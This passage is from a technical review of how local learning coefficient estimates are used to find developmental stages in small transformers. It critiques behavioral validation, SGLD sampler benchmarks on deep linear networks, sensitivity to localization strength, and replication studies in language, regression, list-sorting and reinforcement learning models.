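where α is the share of attention that goes to each position. A score of 0 means all the attention goes to one position, and 1 means an even spread. Several heads become sharply focused during training, and their patterns also come to depend less on the input. Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages "line up closely" with these curves, but they give no step numbers. The network has eight heads, each with separate curves for inputs and outputs, so there are many bends to choose from.

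The matrix that converts inputs and outputs into internal vectors also loses part of its range, starting in the second half of LR2. Hoogland and colleagues note that the LLC estimate begins to rise more slowly at about the same time. This suggests that the peak at step 40,000 need not mark a distinct change in the model. If learning from context raises the estimate while the collapse lowers it, the peak is the point where the two effects cancel, and its position can shift with γ and nβ.

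They found nothing significant in LR5. Part of the reason may be the learning rate, which rises until step 250,000 and then falls steadily toward zero. It is at about 72% of its maximum when LR5 starts and almost zero when the stage ends. The language model's learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't explain the lack of findings in LM5.

### Essential dynamics

The first version's other method for finding transitions looks for forms in the path of the network's outputs, and it also needs no sampler. Hoogland and colleagues called it essential dynamics, a name from the study of molecules. In both networks, the path's three dimensions account for 78% of the variance in the outputs over training.

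To find forms, they smoothed the path and drew the best-fitting circle at each point. They counted a sharp corner, or a stretch where many neighboring points share nearly the same circle, as a form only if it appeared at the same step and with consistent coordinates in all three two-dimensional projections of the path.

Under this definition, the path's coordinate along each component at a form must either equal the form's own coordinate or be at a turning point. Among the coordinates that were not at turning points, the regression model's were 45, 64 and 68, against required values of 45, 61 and 63. The language model's were 109, −31 and 33, against required values of 99, −21 and 33. The agreement is reasonable, but Hoogland and colleagues don't report how often a random path would do as well. They did plot a random walk for comparison and found that the networks' curves resemble it only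 in parts of training.

The table sets the forms beside the boundaries and the closest results from the other tests.

| Boundary | Behavior or structure | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | bigram score lowest, positions start to matter | none |
| 6,500 | previous-token heads strengthen | 7,000 |
| 8,500 | induction heads strengthen afterwards | none |
| 17,000 | induction circuit complete, no exact date | 17,700 |
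| 1,000 | predictions smallest slightly later | 2,500 |
| 40,000 | collapse of weights under way or still to come | 34,500 |
| 126,000 | trend on large inputs changes near 130,000 | 106,100 |
| 320,000 | large-input performance settles | none |

Another form, at step 168,900, falls in the middle of LR4. Hoogland and colleagues count five of the eight boundaries as supported by forms.

The match at 17,000 is useful because no other test gives an exact date there and because the form has a sensible interpretation. The form's most extreme positive outputs often belong to repeated patterns of the kind an induction circuit completes. The form at 7,000 mostly separates cases where the next token begins with a space from cases where it continues a word. This has no obvious connection to previous-token heads, the change that Hoogland and colleagues associate with that boundary.

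The two general methods partly agree on where the transitions are, but essential dynamics finds no form at step 900, where the other tests agree best with the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues did not look for forms in LM5 or LR5, so they could not have found transitions there that the LLC curve does not show. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* says the study of forms needs "many more sanity checks".

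### How independent the tests are

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes the behavioral and structural tests as both "independent" and "hand-crafted". The tests are independent in that they don't use the sampler, but the people who chose them already knew the boundaries. In the revision, Hoogland and colleagues explain that they first divide training into stages and then "search for concomitant changes" to validate the division. Someone who searches for changes near four known training steps can try many measurements and keep those that show a change there.

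In the tests' favor, the in-context learning, prefix-matching and composition scores come from work on transformers published in 2021 and 2022, before the stage boundaries were drawn. Hoogland and colleagues also identified the heads in the induction circuit by their composition scores, not by when their attention changed. They had more freedom in choosing the n-gram scores and the tests on unusual inputs, and in deciding what counted as a match.

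The in-context learning scores, the n-gram scores and the test without positional embeddings all use losses, and so does the LLC estimate, which subtracts the checkpoint's loss. In LR2, the net rise of the LLC estimate is almost exactly what the falling loss would produce, and the loss falls because the network learns from context. A better in-context learning score in LR2 therefore adds little to what the loss already shows. Attention patterns and normalization weights are more independent evidence because they don't use the loss.

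Hoogland and colleagues matched the changes to the boundaries by eye. They did not set a maximum distance for a match or compare their boundaries with randomly placed ones, so some of the matches could be due to chance. Suppose a measurement changes at a random step t between 100 and 50,000, drawn uniformly in log t. By a rough calculation, the change has about a 13% chance of falling within 10% of one of the language model's four boundaries, and about a 29% chance of falling within 25%. The language model has 16 attention heads, so a single score gives 16 curves, and we would expect about two of them to change within 10% of a boundary by chance.

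This is a minor problem for the boundary at 900, where several measurements change at nearly the same checkpoint. It is a bigger problem for boundaries supported only by a rise in a score during the following stage.

Hoogland and colleagues call their findings suggestive and "preliminary evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development, and say that the stages "roughly coincided" with the changes. They don't claim to have listed every development, and they expect plateaus to separate only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. They make no causal claim, and leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy and changes in structure cause one another. If criticized for looking for matches only after drawing the stages, they can reply that the method should work this way, with researchers using the LLC curve to decide when to look and then finding out what changed.

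That reply is reasonable for a tool that suggests where to look. To validate the boundaries, somebody would have to choose the measurements and a rule for dating their changes in advance, then apply both to new training runs. If the LM1–LM2 boundary came at step 1,100 in another run, for example, the bigram minimum should move with it. The other four seeds of each network would be a good place to start. Both versions of the paper describe the tests mainly for one run per network, and the first version leaves figures for other regression runs to an online repository.

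The same measurements could also help test the sampler's settings, since the dates of the changes they detect don't depend on γ or nβ. Researchers could recompute the LLC curve at several settings and check which boundaries stay close to those dates. They would have to report every setting they tried, because choosing the γ that gives the best match would again be searching for agreement.

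## Networks whose learning coefficient is known

Behavioral tests can date a change in a network, but to check whether the sampler estimates the LLC correctly, we need networks whose exact LLC is known. Few such networks exist, because the exact calculation relies on a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. The main exception is the deep linear network, for which Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024.

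### Why deep linear networks have exact answers

A deep linear network with N layers multiplies its input x by N weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them, so its output is W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but splitting it into factors creates degeneracy. For example, multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged.

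In a network with two layers of width 100 that should always output zero, two points can compute the same function with the same loss but have different LLCs. If W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible, W₂ stays invertible under small changes, so nearby the output is zero only where W₁ is zero. Each of the 10,000 entries of W₁ then contributes 1/2, and the LLC is 5,000. If both matrices are zero, the LLC is 3,750. At this second point, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so a method that only counted curved directions would return 0.

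If every layer has width d and the target matrix has rank r, Aoyagi's formula simplifies to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N)

plus a remainder of at most N/16. This is the lowest LLC of any zero-loss point. For ten layers of width 100 and a target of rank 20, it is 1,800 + 1,760 = 3,560. The network has 100,000 weights, so without degeneracy the LLC would be 50,000.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD will find these values. *From Global to Local* proves that the loss of such a network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. With more than one layer, its gradient grows too fast for the existing proofs that SGLD converges, so the accuracy of the estimates has to be tested experimentally.

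### The first tests

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), the first version of the paper that introduced the estimator, aimed mainly to rank coefficients correctly. When it compared two critical points with known coefficients, the estimates were in the right order on average. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) then reported accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

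In the later version of the original paper, Lau and colleagues tested the method on random networks whose learning coefficient is known. The networks fall into six size groups, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The four smaller groups have 99 or 100 networks each, the 10-million group has 93 and the largest has 54. Computing power limited the numbers, and some chains also diverged. The paper doesn't report how many networks were lost to divergence, and leaving out failed runs makes the method look more reliable than it is.

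The remaining estimates lie close to the theoretical values in every group. They are about as accurate at minima found by ordinary training as at minima that Lau and colleagues constructed. The paper plots the relative error but doesn't report its average or how often the estimates rank two networks correctly. Ranking is easy when one network has a thousand times as many parameters as the other.

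Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all zero-loss points, but the sampler starts at a randomly generated point, where the LLC can be higher. Lau and colleagues say they don't expect the two values to differ much, but in the two-layer example above they differ by a third. An estimate that matches the formula could therefore be too low for the sampler's starting point.

Lau and colleagues had to tune the step size separately for each size group, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks down to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. As a guide, they borrowed a check from samplers that reject a proposed step when numerical error has made it implausible. They calculate the probability of acceptance without rejecting anything, and recommend an average between 0.90 and 0.95. (Their appendix gives the adjustment backwards. A low acceptance probability calls for a smaller step size, not a larger one.)

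Within each group, the acceptance probability still varied between networks and was low for some. Lau and colleagues conclude that the right step size depends on the local geometry as well as network size, and that this geometry varies between regions of parameter space. A training run passes through many such regions, and the learning coefficient is usually estimated with the same step size in all of them.

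### Five samplers and their step sizes

*From Global to Local* fixes the problem with the theoretical values by constructing two kinds of points whose own LLC is known. "Special" points are the most degenerate zero-loss points of a network and have the LLC that Aoyagi's formula gives. "Generic" points are usually less degenerate, and finding their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. This takes too long for large networks, so the generic points come from networks with at most about 10,000 parameters. The special points come from four groups of networks, with about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters.

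Each experiment has 100 networks, with one chain of 50,000 steps per network and only the last 5,000 steps counted. The benchmark compares five samplers:

- **SGLD**, the sampler behind the published stage boundaries.
- **RMSPropSGLD**, which gives each parameter its own step size.
- **AdamSGLD**, which does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average.
- **SGHMC**, which gives the parameters momentum and slows them with friction.
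- **SGNHT**, which also has momentum but adjusts the friction as it runs.

The main measure is the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. All five samplers have an average error near zero at some step size, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD have a wider range of good step sizes. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverge at the step sizes where the remaining chains have an average error near zero. Tuning SGLD until no chain diverges would therefore tend to give estimates that are too low.

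The two adaptive samplers also did better at combining low average error with low spread. Their advantage is clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000. The 100,000-parameter networks are the closest in size to the regression transformer, so the case against plain SGLD is weakest at that transformer's size.

A step size that is too large is easy to notice with RMSPropSGLD, because the estimates jump orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces don't obviously show that anything is wrong. *From Global to Local* counts this in favor of RMSPropSGLD, since nobody can check a transformer's estimate against an exact value.

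### Why adaptive samplers tolerate more step sizes

A possible explanation is that the steepest direction limits the step size and the shallowest one determines how long the chain must be. On a quadratic landscape, ignoring the pull toward the checkpoint, SGLD diverges in a direction of curvature h if εnβh exceeds 4, and it needs about 2/(εnβh) steps to settle in that direction.

Suppose the steepest curvature is 10,000 times the shallowest. With ε at a tenth of the stability limit, overshooting inflates the steepest direction's contribution by 11%, while the shallowest direction takes 50,000 steps to settle, which is the entire length of a chain in the benchmark. A larger ε would increase the inflation and a smaller one would slow the settling, so no step size works well for both directions.

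RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient and uses the step size

ε / (√v + a)

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a quadratic direction, the typical squared gradient is h/(nβ), so the step size shrinks roughly as 1/√h. The speed at which the sampler settles then grows with √h instead of h, and a 10,000-fold spread in speed becomes a 100-fold one. In the example, the shallowest direction would settle in about 500 steps.

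The gradient, the pull and the noise variance all scale with the same step size, so the sampler's target distribution stays the same as long as v changes slowly. Separate step sizes help less if the steep and shallow directions mix many weights instead of lining up with individual ones.

### Putting two networks in order

For a training curve, the order of the estimates matters more than their size. *From Global to Local* therefore counts how often the estimates for two networks in a group have the same order as the true values, across all pairs. Guessing would get the order right 50% of the time. In the larger groups, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserve the order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give the numbers in the text.

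With these two samplers, the ranking of networks by estimated learning coefficient becomes reliable at smaller step sizes than the estimates themselves do. At those step sizes the chains are presumably too short to reach their typical loss, but if they fall short by a similar proportion in every network, the ranking is still correct, which would help in locating stage boundaries.

But the pairs are much easier to rank than neighboring checkpoints. Networks in the 10-million group have 2 to 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so by the formula above their coefficients range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million. By a rough calculation, only about 7% of random pairs have coefficients within 10% of each other. A sampler that ordered those pairs at random and the rest correctly would still score about 96%.

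Neighboring checkpoints on a training curve often differ by far less than 10%, so a score restricted to close pairs would be more informative. Anyone with the benchmark's estimates could calculate it.

### The error depends on the degeneracy

The comparison of special and generic points matters most for the stages. *From Global to Local* used the known answers to pick the most accurate step size for each sampler, which isn't possible with a transformer because the true values are unknown. Even with this tuning, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones. Raising the step size didn't fix this and mostly caused more numerical failures.

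RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated the learning coefficient at generic points, but at most mildly at special ones. The paper gives no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of point in these small networks. All five samplers gave noisier estimates at special points.

The error therefore changes with the degeneracy, which the LLC curve is supposed to track. But the direction of the error is fairly reassuring, because the curve would still fall if a network moved from a generic point to a special one. SGLD would exaggerate the fall by estimating the LLC too low at the end, and the adaptive samplers would exaggerate it by estimating the LLC too high at the start.

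That would keep turning points in place if the error depended only on the LLC. But two parameter settings can have the same LLC even though the loss around them is shaped differently, and these experiments don't show whether the error would be the same at both.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of zero-loss points, but for other losses it can be lower. The loss w⁴, for example, has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4. A sampler could pass every test in the benchmark and still estimate the LLC poorly for losses of this kind.

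The benchmark's settings also differ from the transformers'. With γ = 1 and a million data points, its cutoff on curvature, γ/nβ, is about 0.00001. The cutoff is 4.6 for the two-layer language model and between 0.1 and 1 for the regression model. The losses have different scales, so we can't compare these numbers exactly, but SGLD probably misses many more shallow directions with the transformer settings. The benchmark shows that SGLD can be accurate with a weak pull and a high nβ, but it provides little evidence about its accuracy with the settings that produced the published boundaries.

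### Changing γ on a finished network

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of γ directly in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Their networks learned addition modulo a prime p and had one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs.

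Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and the SGLD step size, using the same trained model throughout, and the final estimates varied by orders of magnitude. At each of several step sizes, they found what they call a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate, with higher estimates when the pull was weaker. They give no slopes in the text. They conclude that exact comparisons between theory and estimates are difficult, and that anyone comparing estimates must keep the sampler's settings constant.

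They also derived a formula for the LLC of these networks. At a typical solution of the kind they expect late in training, it is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. Because the estimates depend so much on γ, Cullen and colleagues check only whether the final estimate grows linearly with p and with K, and it does. But this is a weak test. The network has 3pK parameters, and half of that is 81,408, less than 1% above the formula's value, so a sampler whose estimates were just proportional to the parameter count would also pass.

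Constant settings are necessary for a fair comparison, but they don't guarantee one. If γ is also on a logarithmic scale, each straight line is a power law, with the estimate proportional to γ^(−b) for some b. If b is the same at every checkpoint, changing γ multiplies the whole curve by a constant, and no turning point moves. But if b is 0.5 at one checkpoint and 0.6 at another, a tenfold increase in γ changes the ratio of their estimates by 26%. Cullen and colleagues report this sweep only for the final model, so we don't know how much b varies during training.

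When γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the quadratic formula reduces to nβ times the trace of the Hessian, divided by 2γ. The slope b is then 1 at every checkpoint, and the turning points no longer depend on γ. But the estimates would then measure total curvature rather than the LLC, so turning points that stay the same as γ changes are not enough to show that the estimates are right.

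This may be relevant to the paper's own training curves. With a fixed γ of 5 and nβ of 30, the LLC estimate rises to a peak and then falls as the network starts to generalize. The average over 100 training seeds follows the same pattern. A separate estimate of the Hessian's trace stays close to the LLC curve until the end of this transition and also peaks before generalization. Since the trace doesn't depend on γ, it is good evidence that the peak is real, but weaker evidence that the peak reflects degeneracy beyond ordinary curvature. After the transition, the LLC estimate keeps falling while the trace rises, so the two measure different things there.

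Keeping the sampler's settings constant also conflicts with keeping it accurate. Lau and colleagues likewise calibrated once and reused the settings for every checkpoint in their image-classifier experiments, although their deep linear tests had shown that the best step size depends on the local geometry. If each checkpoint were tuned separately, the curve would reflect changes in the settings as well as changes in the network. Rerunning the whole curve at each of several fixed settings avoids this, and the acceptance probability at each checkpoint would help show where a setting fits badly.

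### How much uneven error a boundary can survive

Suppose the estimate at training step t is λ(t) · [1 + e(t)], where e is the relative error. A constant e only rescales the curve, so the turning points stay in place. If e changes during training, the estimate has a turning point where

λ′/λ = −e′/(1 + e)

The estimated curve is flat where the relative changes in the true LLC and in 1 + e cancel. A drift in the error can therefore move a turning point, remove it or create a false one.

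In the two-layer language model, the dip in LM3 is about 3% of the estimate's height at step 6,500, if the untrained network's estimate is close to zero. An error that drifted by 3% between steps 6,500 and 8,500 could hide a real dip of this size or produce a false one. The regression model's peak at step 40,000 would still appear with a drift of that size, though it could shift.

Neither the deep linear tests of Lau and colleagues nor the benchmark in *From Global to Local* measures this drift. Both estimate the LLC at constructed minima, and Lau and colleagues also estimate it at the end points of training. *From Global to Local* estimates the LLC along a training run only for an attention head whose true LLC is unknown. Cullen and colleagues estimated whole training curves, but with only one group of sampler settings.

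The closest thing to a test along a training run measures influence between training examples rather than the learning coefficient. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran RMSPropSGLD from checkpoints throughout the training of a two-layer deep linear network to estimate how strongly each training example influences the loss on the others. They compared the estimates with a mathematical derivation and with networks retrained without one example. All three methods showed similar rises, falls and changes of sign over training. This kind of sampler can therefore recover the timing of changes in at least one small network, but the LLC estimate depends on the average loss across the samples, whereas influence depends on how two losses vary together.

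The exact formulas apply only at zero-loss points, which most real checkpoints have not reached, so a direct test on real checkpoints would be hard. But researchers could build an artificial training run from minima. In the ten-layer network of width 100, raising the target's rank from 20 to 21 raises the lowest LLC from 3,560 to 3,596, or 1%. A series of these lowest-LLC minima whose rank climbs from 20 to 30 and then returns to 20 would have a peak at a known place, with small steps on either side. Running the sampler on this series at several values of γ and ε would show how far the estimated peak moves. This test would not show how the downhill slope at a real checkpoint affects the estimate.

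## Repeat measurements in small models with other settings

Nobody has reported rerunning the boundary rule over a range of sampler settings. Later studies used other settings on the same or similar networks, but none aimed to test the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues studied the same two-layer language model again. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used almost no localization. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) measured small networks that sort numbers.

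| Study | ε | γ | nβ | Chains × steps | √(εT) | 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language | 0.001 | 100 | 21.7 | 20 × 200 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 0.0003 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 10 × 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Wang and colleagues, language | 0.001 | 200 | 30 | 4 × 200 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 30 | 8 × 4,000 | 0.45 | 10 |
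| Urdshals and Urdshals, two heads | 0.00003 | 56 | 82 | 4 × 60,000 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

The last two columns give the reach of the noise and the cap set by the pull toward the checkpoint. The smaller number limits how far a parameter can move in a flat direction. The caps assume that each γ gives the standard pull; with half that pull, they would be 1.4 times as large. The pull sets the limit in every row except the one for Carroll and colleagues, where the chain ends long before the pull has any effect.

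Only the study by Wang and colleagues uses the same training run as an earlier row. In the other studies, the task, data, network and settings all differ. If the same rise and fall appears in all of them, it is unlikely to come from one unlucky choice of γ. But if a boundary is missing or comes at a different step, we can't tell whether the sampler or the network caused the difference.

### The same language model, measured again

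If the settings don't matter, the boundaries should fall at the same steps, because the training run is the same. Wang and colleagues estimated the whole-model curve on the Pile and on several other kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles, simple stories, scientific abstracts, other human languages and computer code. Except on code, the curves look much like the original moved up or down.

The dip in LM3 did not stay put, however. On some of the datasets, apparently including the Pile, it ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. On the simple stories, the other languages and the code, it flattened out. (The account isn't entirely consistent, because Wang and colleagues also write that on scientific abstracts the fall continues into LM4.)

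They think the sampler's settings are more likely than the datasets to have caused these changes, and they point to a small increase in nβ "from 23 to 30". If they are right, a modest change in one setting moved the only two turning points in the language model's curve by 15% and 6%. These turning points were supposed to be the curve's most reliable boundaries.

They did not test this explanation, and nβ may not be the only setting that changed. The published nβ for the original curve is 21.7, not 23, and the published γ is 100. If γ doubled from 100 to 200, the cutoff on curvature, γ/nβ, rose from 4.6 to 6.7. If the original γ was already 200, as in the table in the paper's first version, the cutoff fell from 9.2 to 6.7. So we don't know whether the second sampler counted more or fewer shallow directions than the first. The second sampler also used a fifth as many chains, which makes the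 random error about 2.2 times as large, and the original dip was only 1.57 deep.

Wang and colleagues also trained three more networks with different seeds, and some of these had no LM3 at all, but Hoogland and colleagues found the stage in all five of their runs. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their three networks are among those five, so the disagreement could come from the networks or from the measurement. Either way, LM3 now looks less consistent than the five runs suggested. In a run without the dip, the curve may have no turning points, in which case every boundary depends on the tolerance.

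### What the curves for single heads add

In every run, the estimates for one group of attention heads began to fall after LM2, even when the whole-model estimate did not. Wang and colleagues call these multigram heads, because they mostly memorize common combinations of three or four tokens. So something does change around that time, but whether the whole-model estimate also falls probably depends on how fast the estimate for the rest of the network is rising, although estimates for single heads don't simply add up to the whole-model estimate.

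A test that doesn't involve SGLD also supports a change in these heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one first-layer head with its average and looked at which predictions got worse. At step 8,500, the head helped to complete words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end of training, it helped to close brackets instead.

The head curves also show that a single stage can contain several events. When Wang and colleagues measured the two induction heads on code, one head's estimate peaked several thousand steps after the other's. They then disabled each head in turn and tracked the remaining network's in-context learning score. In each case, the score dropped when the estimate for the other induction head peaked. When they let the sampler vary both heads together, the estimate peaked where the intact network's score stopped dropping.

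This is a better match than a score that merely rises "during LM4", because it links a peak to a dated change in behavior. But it also means that the whole-model boundary at step 17,000 can't mark when both heads formed.

### Curvature in the language model

Wang and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian for this model by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s. The estimate hardly changed with the number of vectors or text samples, whereas they found that the LLC estimate depended on tuning. The trace seems to show the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. After step 17,000 it keeps rising, while the LLC estimate nearly levels off. The trace therefore supports one of the tolerance boundaries and only one end of the LM3 dip.

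In the same appendix, Wang and colleagues put the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over the whole run at about 5,000. In a quadratic landscape, their sampler would diverge in any direction with a curvature above about 127, and the original sampler would diverge above about 180. If the Hessian and the sampler use the same scale for the loss, the curvature in the sharpest directions is far above both limits.

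The chains nevertheless gave usable curves, so the loss presumably stops rising quadratically within the distance the sampler covers. In those directions, the estimate would then measure neither the number of curved directions nor the LLC. Three text samples are very few for measuring an eigenvalue, so 5,000 may be too high, but the original sampler would be within its limit only if that figure were about 28 times too high.

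### Regression with almost no localization

Carroll and colleagues used the same kind of regression problem as Hoogland and colleagues, with eight hidden weights instead of four and sixteen examples instead of eight. Their main network has 2.65 million parameters, about fifty times as many as the original regression model.

They also changed where the hidden weights come from. In most runs, each sequence used one of M fixed sets of weights, called tasks, with M between 1 and 32,768. When M is between about 16 and 128, the network first learns a general method that works for any task, then specializes in the M fixed tasks. Its loss on other tasks therefore falls and then rises. The step where this loss is lowest marks the switch, and finding it doesn't require the sampler. The switch ranges from step 2,570 for M = 16 to step 14,700 for M = 128.

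To choose the sampler's settings, Carroll and colleagues tried many values of ε and nβ at a selection of checkpoints and plotted the estimate against ε. They looked for a range of ε where the estimate hardly changes, which appears as an "elbow" in the plot. Among the settings with such a range, they chose the highest nβ and then the largest ε, since larger steps need shorter chains.

They report no sweep over γ, although they write that stable estimates in the middle of training depend particularly on the localization strength. This gap matters less than it seems to, because γ has almost no effect at the value they used. Without a pull, a quadratic direction of curvature h contributes

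½ · (1 − exp(−εnβhs))

to the estimate after s steps. The chain's length therefore takes over the role of the cutoff. Over the 1,500 steps that Carroll and colleagues kept, a direction with a curvature of about 0.14 contributes half its full amount.

For the original regression model, the corresponding curvature is 0.1 or 1, depending on which published pull is correct. If it is 0.1, the two samplers count nearly the same directions, even though one γ is more than a thousand times the other. That would make the comparison a much weaker test of the settings than the table suggests.

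Under the same formula, doubling ε with a fixed number of steps halves the cutoff. A flat stretch in the plot of the ε sweep therefore suggests that few directions lie near the cutoff at that checkpoint. This evidence is limited because Carroll and colleagues judged flatness by eye and used chains of only 1,500 steps for the sweep.

### Had the chains settled?

Carroll and colleagues checked convergence more carefully than the earlier studies, but their checks gave conflicting results. The Geweke diagnostic is the difference between the average of the first 10% of a chain after burn-in and the average of the last 50%, divided by the expected random error in that difference. Values between −2 and 2 suggest that the chain has settled, but most of theirs were well outside this range.

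They considered the test too sensitive to tiny trends and replaced it with the same difference as a percentage of the overall average. This percentage was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The worst cases included final checkpoints of runs with few tasks, where the traces were still visibly moving.

A drift of 1% or 2% hardly matters for a large feature such as the rise in LR2. A dip like the one in LM3, about 3% of the curve's height, would be less reliable, particularly if some checkpoints drift and others don't. We also can't tell from a comparison within 1,500 steps how far the estimate would move in a chain ten times as long.

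### Agreement with the behavioral date

Except when M is very small, the curves plateau early, then rise, and fall late in training. Hoogland and colleagues found broadly the same shape, and it also appeared in three smaller versions of the network, so the overall rise and fall is not limited to one small transformer. Carroll and colleagues did not apply the boundary rule or list any boundaries, so their results provide little evidence about exact positions. They also describe no late rise like LR5, but their learning rate stayed constant after step 50,000, whereas the original learning rate fell during LR5.

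For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC estimate jumps at about the step where the loss on unlisted tasks is lowest. This makes sense if a solution that memorizes a list of tasks is more complex than the general method.

For larger intermediate values, the jump is faint or absent. The behavioral switch then comes near or during the general fall in the estimate, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that the fall may hide it. So a change that is visible in a simple loss on new tasks can fail to show up in an LLC curve, probably because two opposite effects partly cancel.

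### Transformers that sort lists

Urdshals and Urdshals trained one-layer transformers to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The networks are small enough that their weights can be charted to show which numbers each head attends to and which it copies, so researchers can directly check what changed.

The main network has two heads. It learns to sort in the first hundred or so steps, while the LLC estimate rises steeply. The estimate then stays roughly level while both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally the heads divide the numbers between them, and the estimate falls.

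Urdshals and Urdshals placed these boundaries by eye, using the charts as well as the curves. They note that they would have lost the middle stage if they had used only peaks and troughs. A rule with a tolerance might keep it, so this stage has the same weakness as LM1–LM2 and the other tolerance boundaries.

They tuned the sampler separately for each variant of the network, looking for settings where small changes made no difference to the estimate. The step size ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, nβ from 26 to 82, and the chains from 4,000 to 400,000 steps. But γ was always 32 or 56, so the cap on the sampler's movement hardly varied. These are the most useful of their variants for judging the LLC:

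| Network or data | Change in the heads | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | divide the numbers | falls |
| Two heads, no weight decay | partly divide the numbers | falls between steps 1,985 and 10,066 |
| Two heads, no layer normalization | divide the numbers much later | peaks, then falls |
| One head | nothing to divide, but new stripes in the chart | falls slightly |
| Three heads | third head starts to oppose the others near step 5,859 | no matching change |
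| Numbers up to 200 | one head takes on the whole range late in training | no fall |
| Some neighbors swapped in the lists | take nearly opposite roles | no fall |

The fall in the estimate that accompanies the division of numbers appears with several step sizes and values of nβ, and without weight decay, which is fairly good evidence that it isn't an artifact of one choice of settings. But the estimate also falls slightly in the network with one head, so dividing the numbers can't be the only cause. In the last three rows, the heads reorganize but the estimate doesn't reflect the change.

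The separate tuning also makes it harder to compare the heights of the curves. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that a network trained on lists of closely spaced numbers ends up simpler than the main one, because its final estimate is lower. They used a γ of 32 for that network and 56 for the main one. In a quadratic landscape, a smaller γ weakens the pull and raises the estimate, so the difference in γ can't explain the lower result. The step size and chain length also differed, though, and their effects are harder to predict.

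### A reinforcement learner with recognizable phases

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a stricter method to determine when changes occur. In its experiment, a network learns by trial and error to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere.

The network passes through a few recognizable strategies. At first it moves up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese is. In a common intermediate phase it still moves only up or left, but goes through the cheese if possible. In the last phase it heads straight for the cheese.

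The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate exactly the network's strategy and its regret, which is the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward the network gets. A phase here is a level stretch, not a period of change like LM1 or LR1. The researchers counted a phase as present when the strategy was within 15% of the maximum possible distance from that phase's ideal form. The 15% threshold is also a choice, but it doesn't depend on the sampler.

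The estimates come from an adaptive sampler instead of plain SGLD. They rise rapidly when the network moves to a new phase, and later phases have higher values. In the first phase, the estimate is 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 training seeds, so it varies by about a fifth even when the behavior is the same.

The agreement at the transitions is close, but some of it may come from how the LLC is estimated. The estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own regret, so the rising LLC curve could be largely the regret curve inverted, much as the loss accounts for the rises in LR1 and LR2.

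That can't explain the last phase. The estimate gradually falls in every run, while the strategy and the regret hardly change. The researchers attribute the fall to a change in how the weights represent the same strategy. The boundary rule would probably place a turning point where the fall begins, close to the real transition, and then count the fall as another stage. A researcher with only the LLC curve could spend a long time looking for a new behavior in that stage.

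## Image classifiers: slope and minibatch noise in the estimate

At most checkpoints on an LLC curve, the loss still slopes downhill. In June 2026, Cai calculated how this slope affects the estimate and tried a different statistic on small image classifiers. The classifiers are much simpler than the transformers, but the calculation applies to any network.

### What a slope does to the standard estimate

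Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is a tilted plane with no curvature at all:

ℓ(w∗ + u) = ℓ(w∗) + g · u

Here g is the gradient at the checkpoint and u is the displacement from it. The localized distribution is then proportional to

exp(−nβ g · u − (γ/2)‖u‖²)

This is a normal distribution centered at −nβg/γ, with variance 1/γ in every direction. In other words, the sampler slides downhill until the pull toward the checkpoint balances the slope. The average loss there is nβ‖g‖²/γ below the checkpoint's own, so the standard estimate is

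λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

A slope alone therefore makes the estimate negative, and the size of the effect depends on γ.

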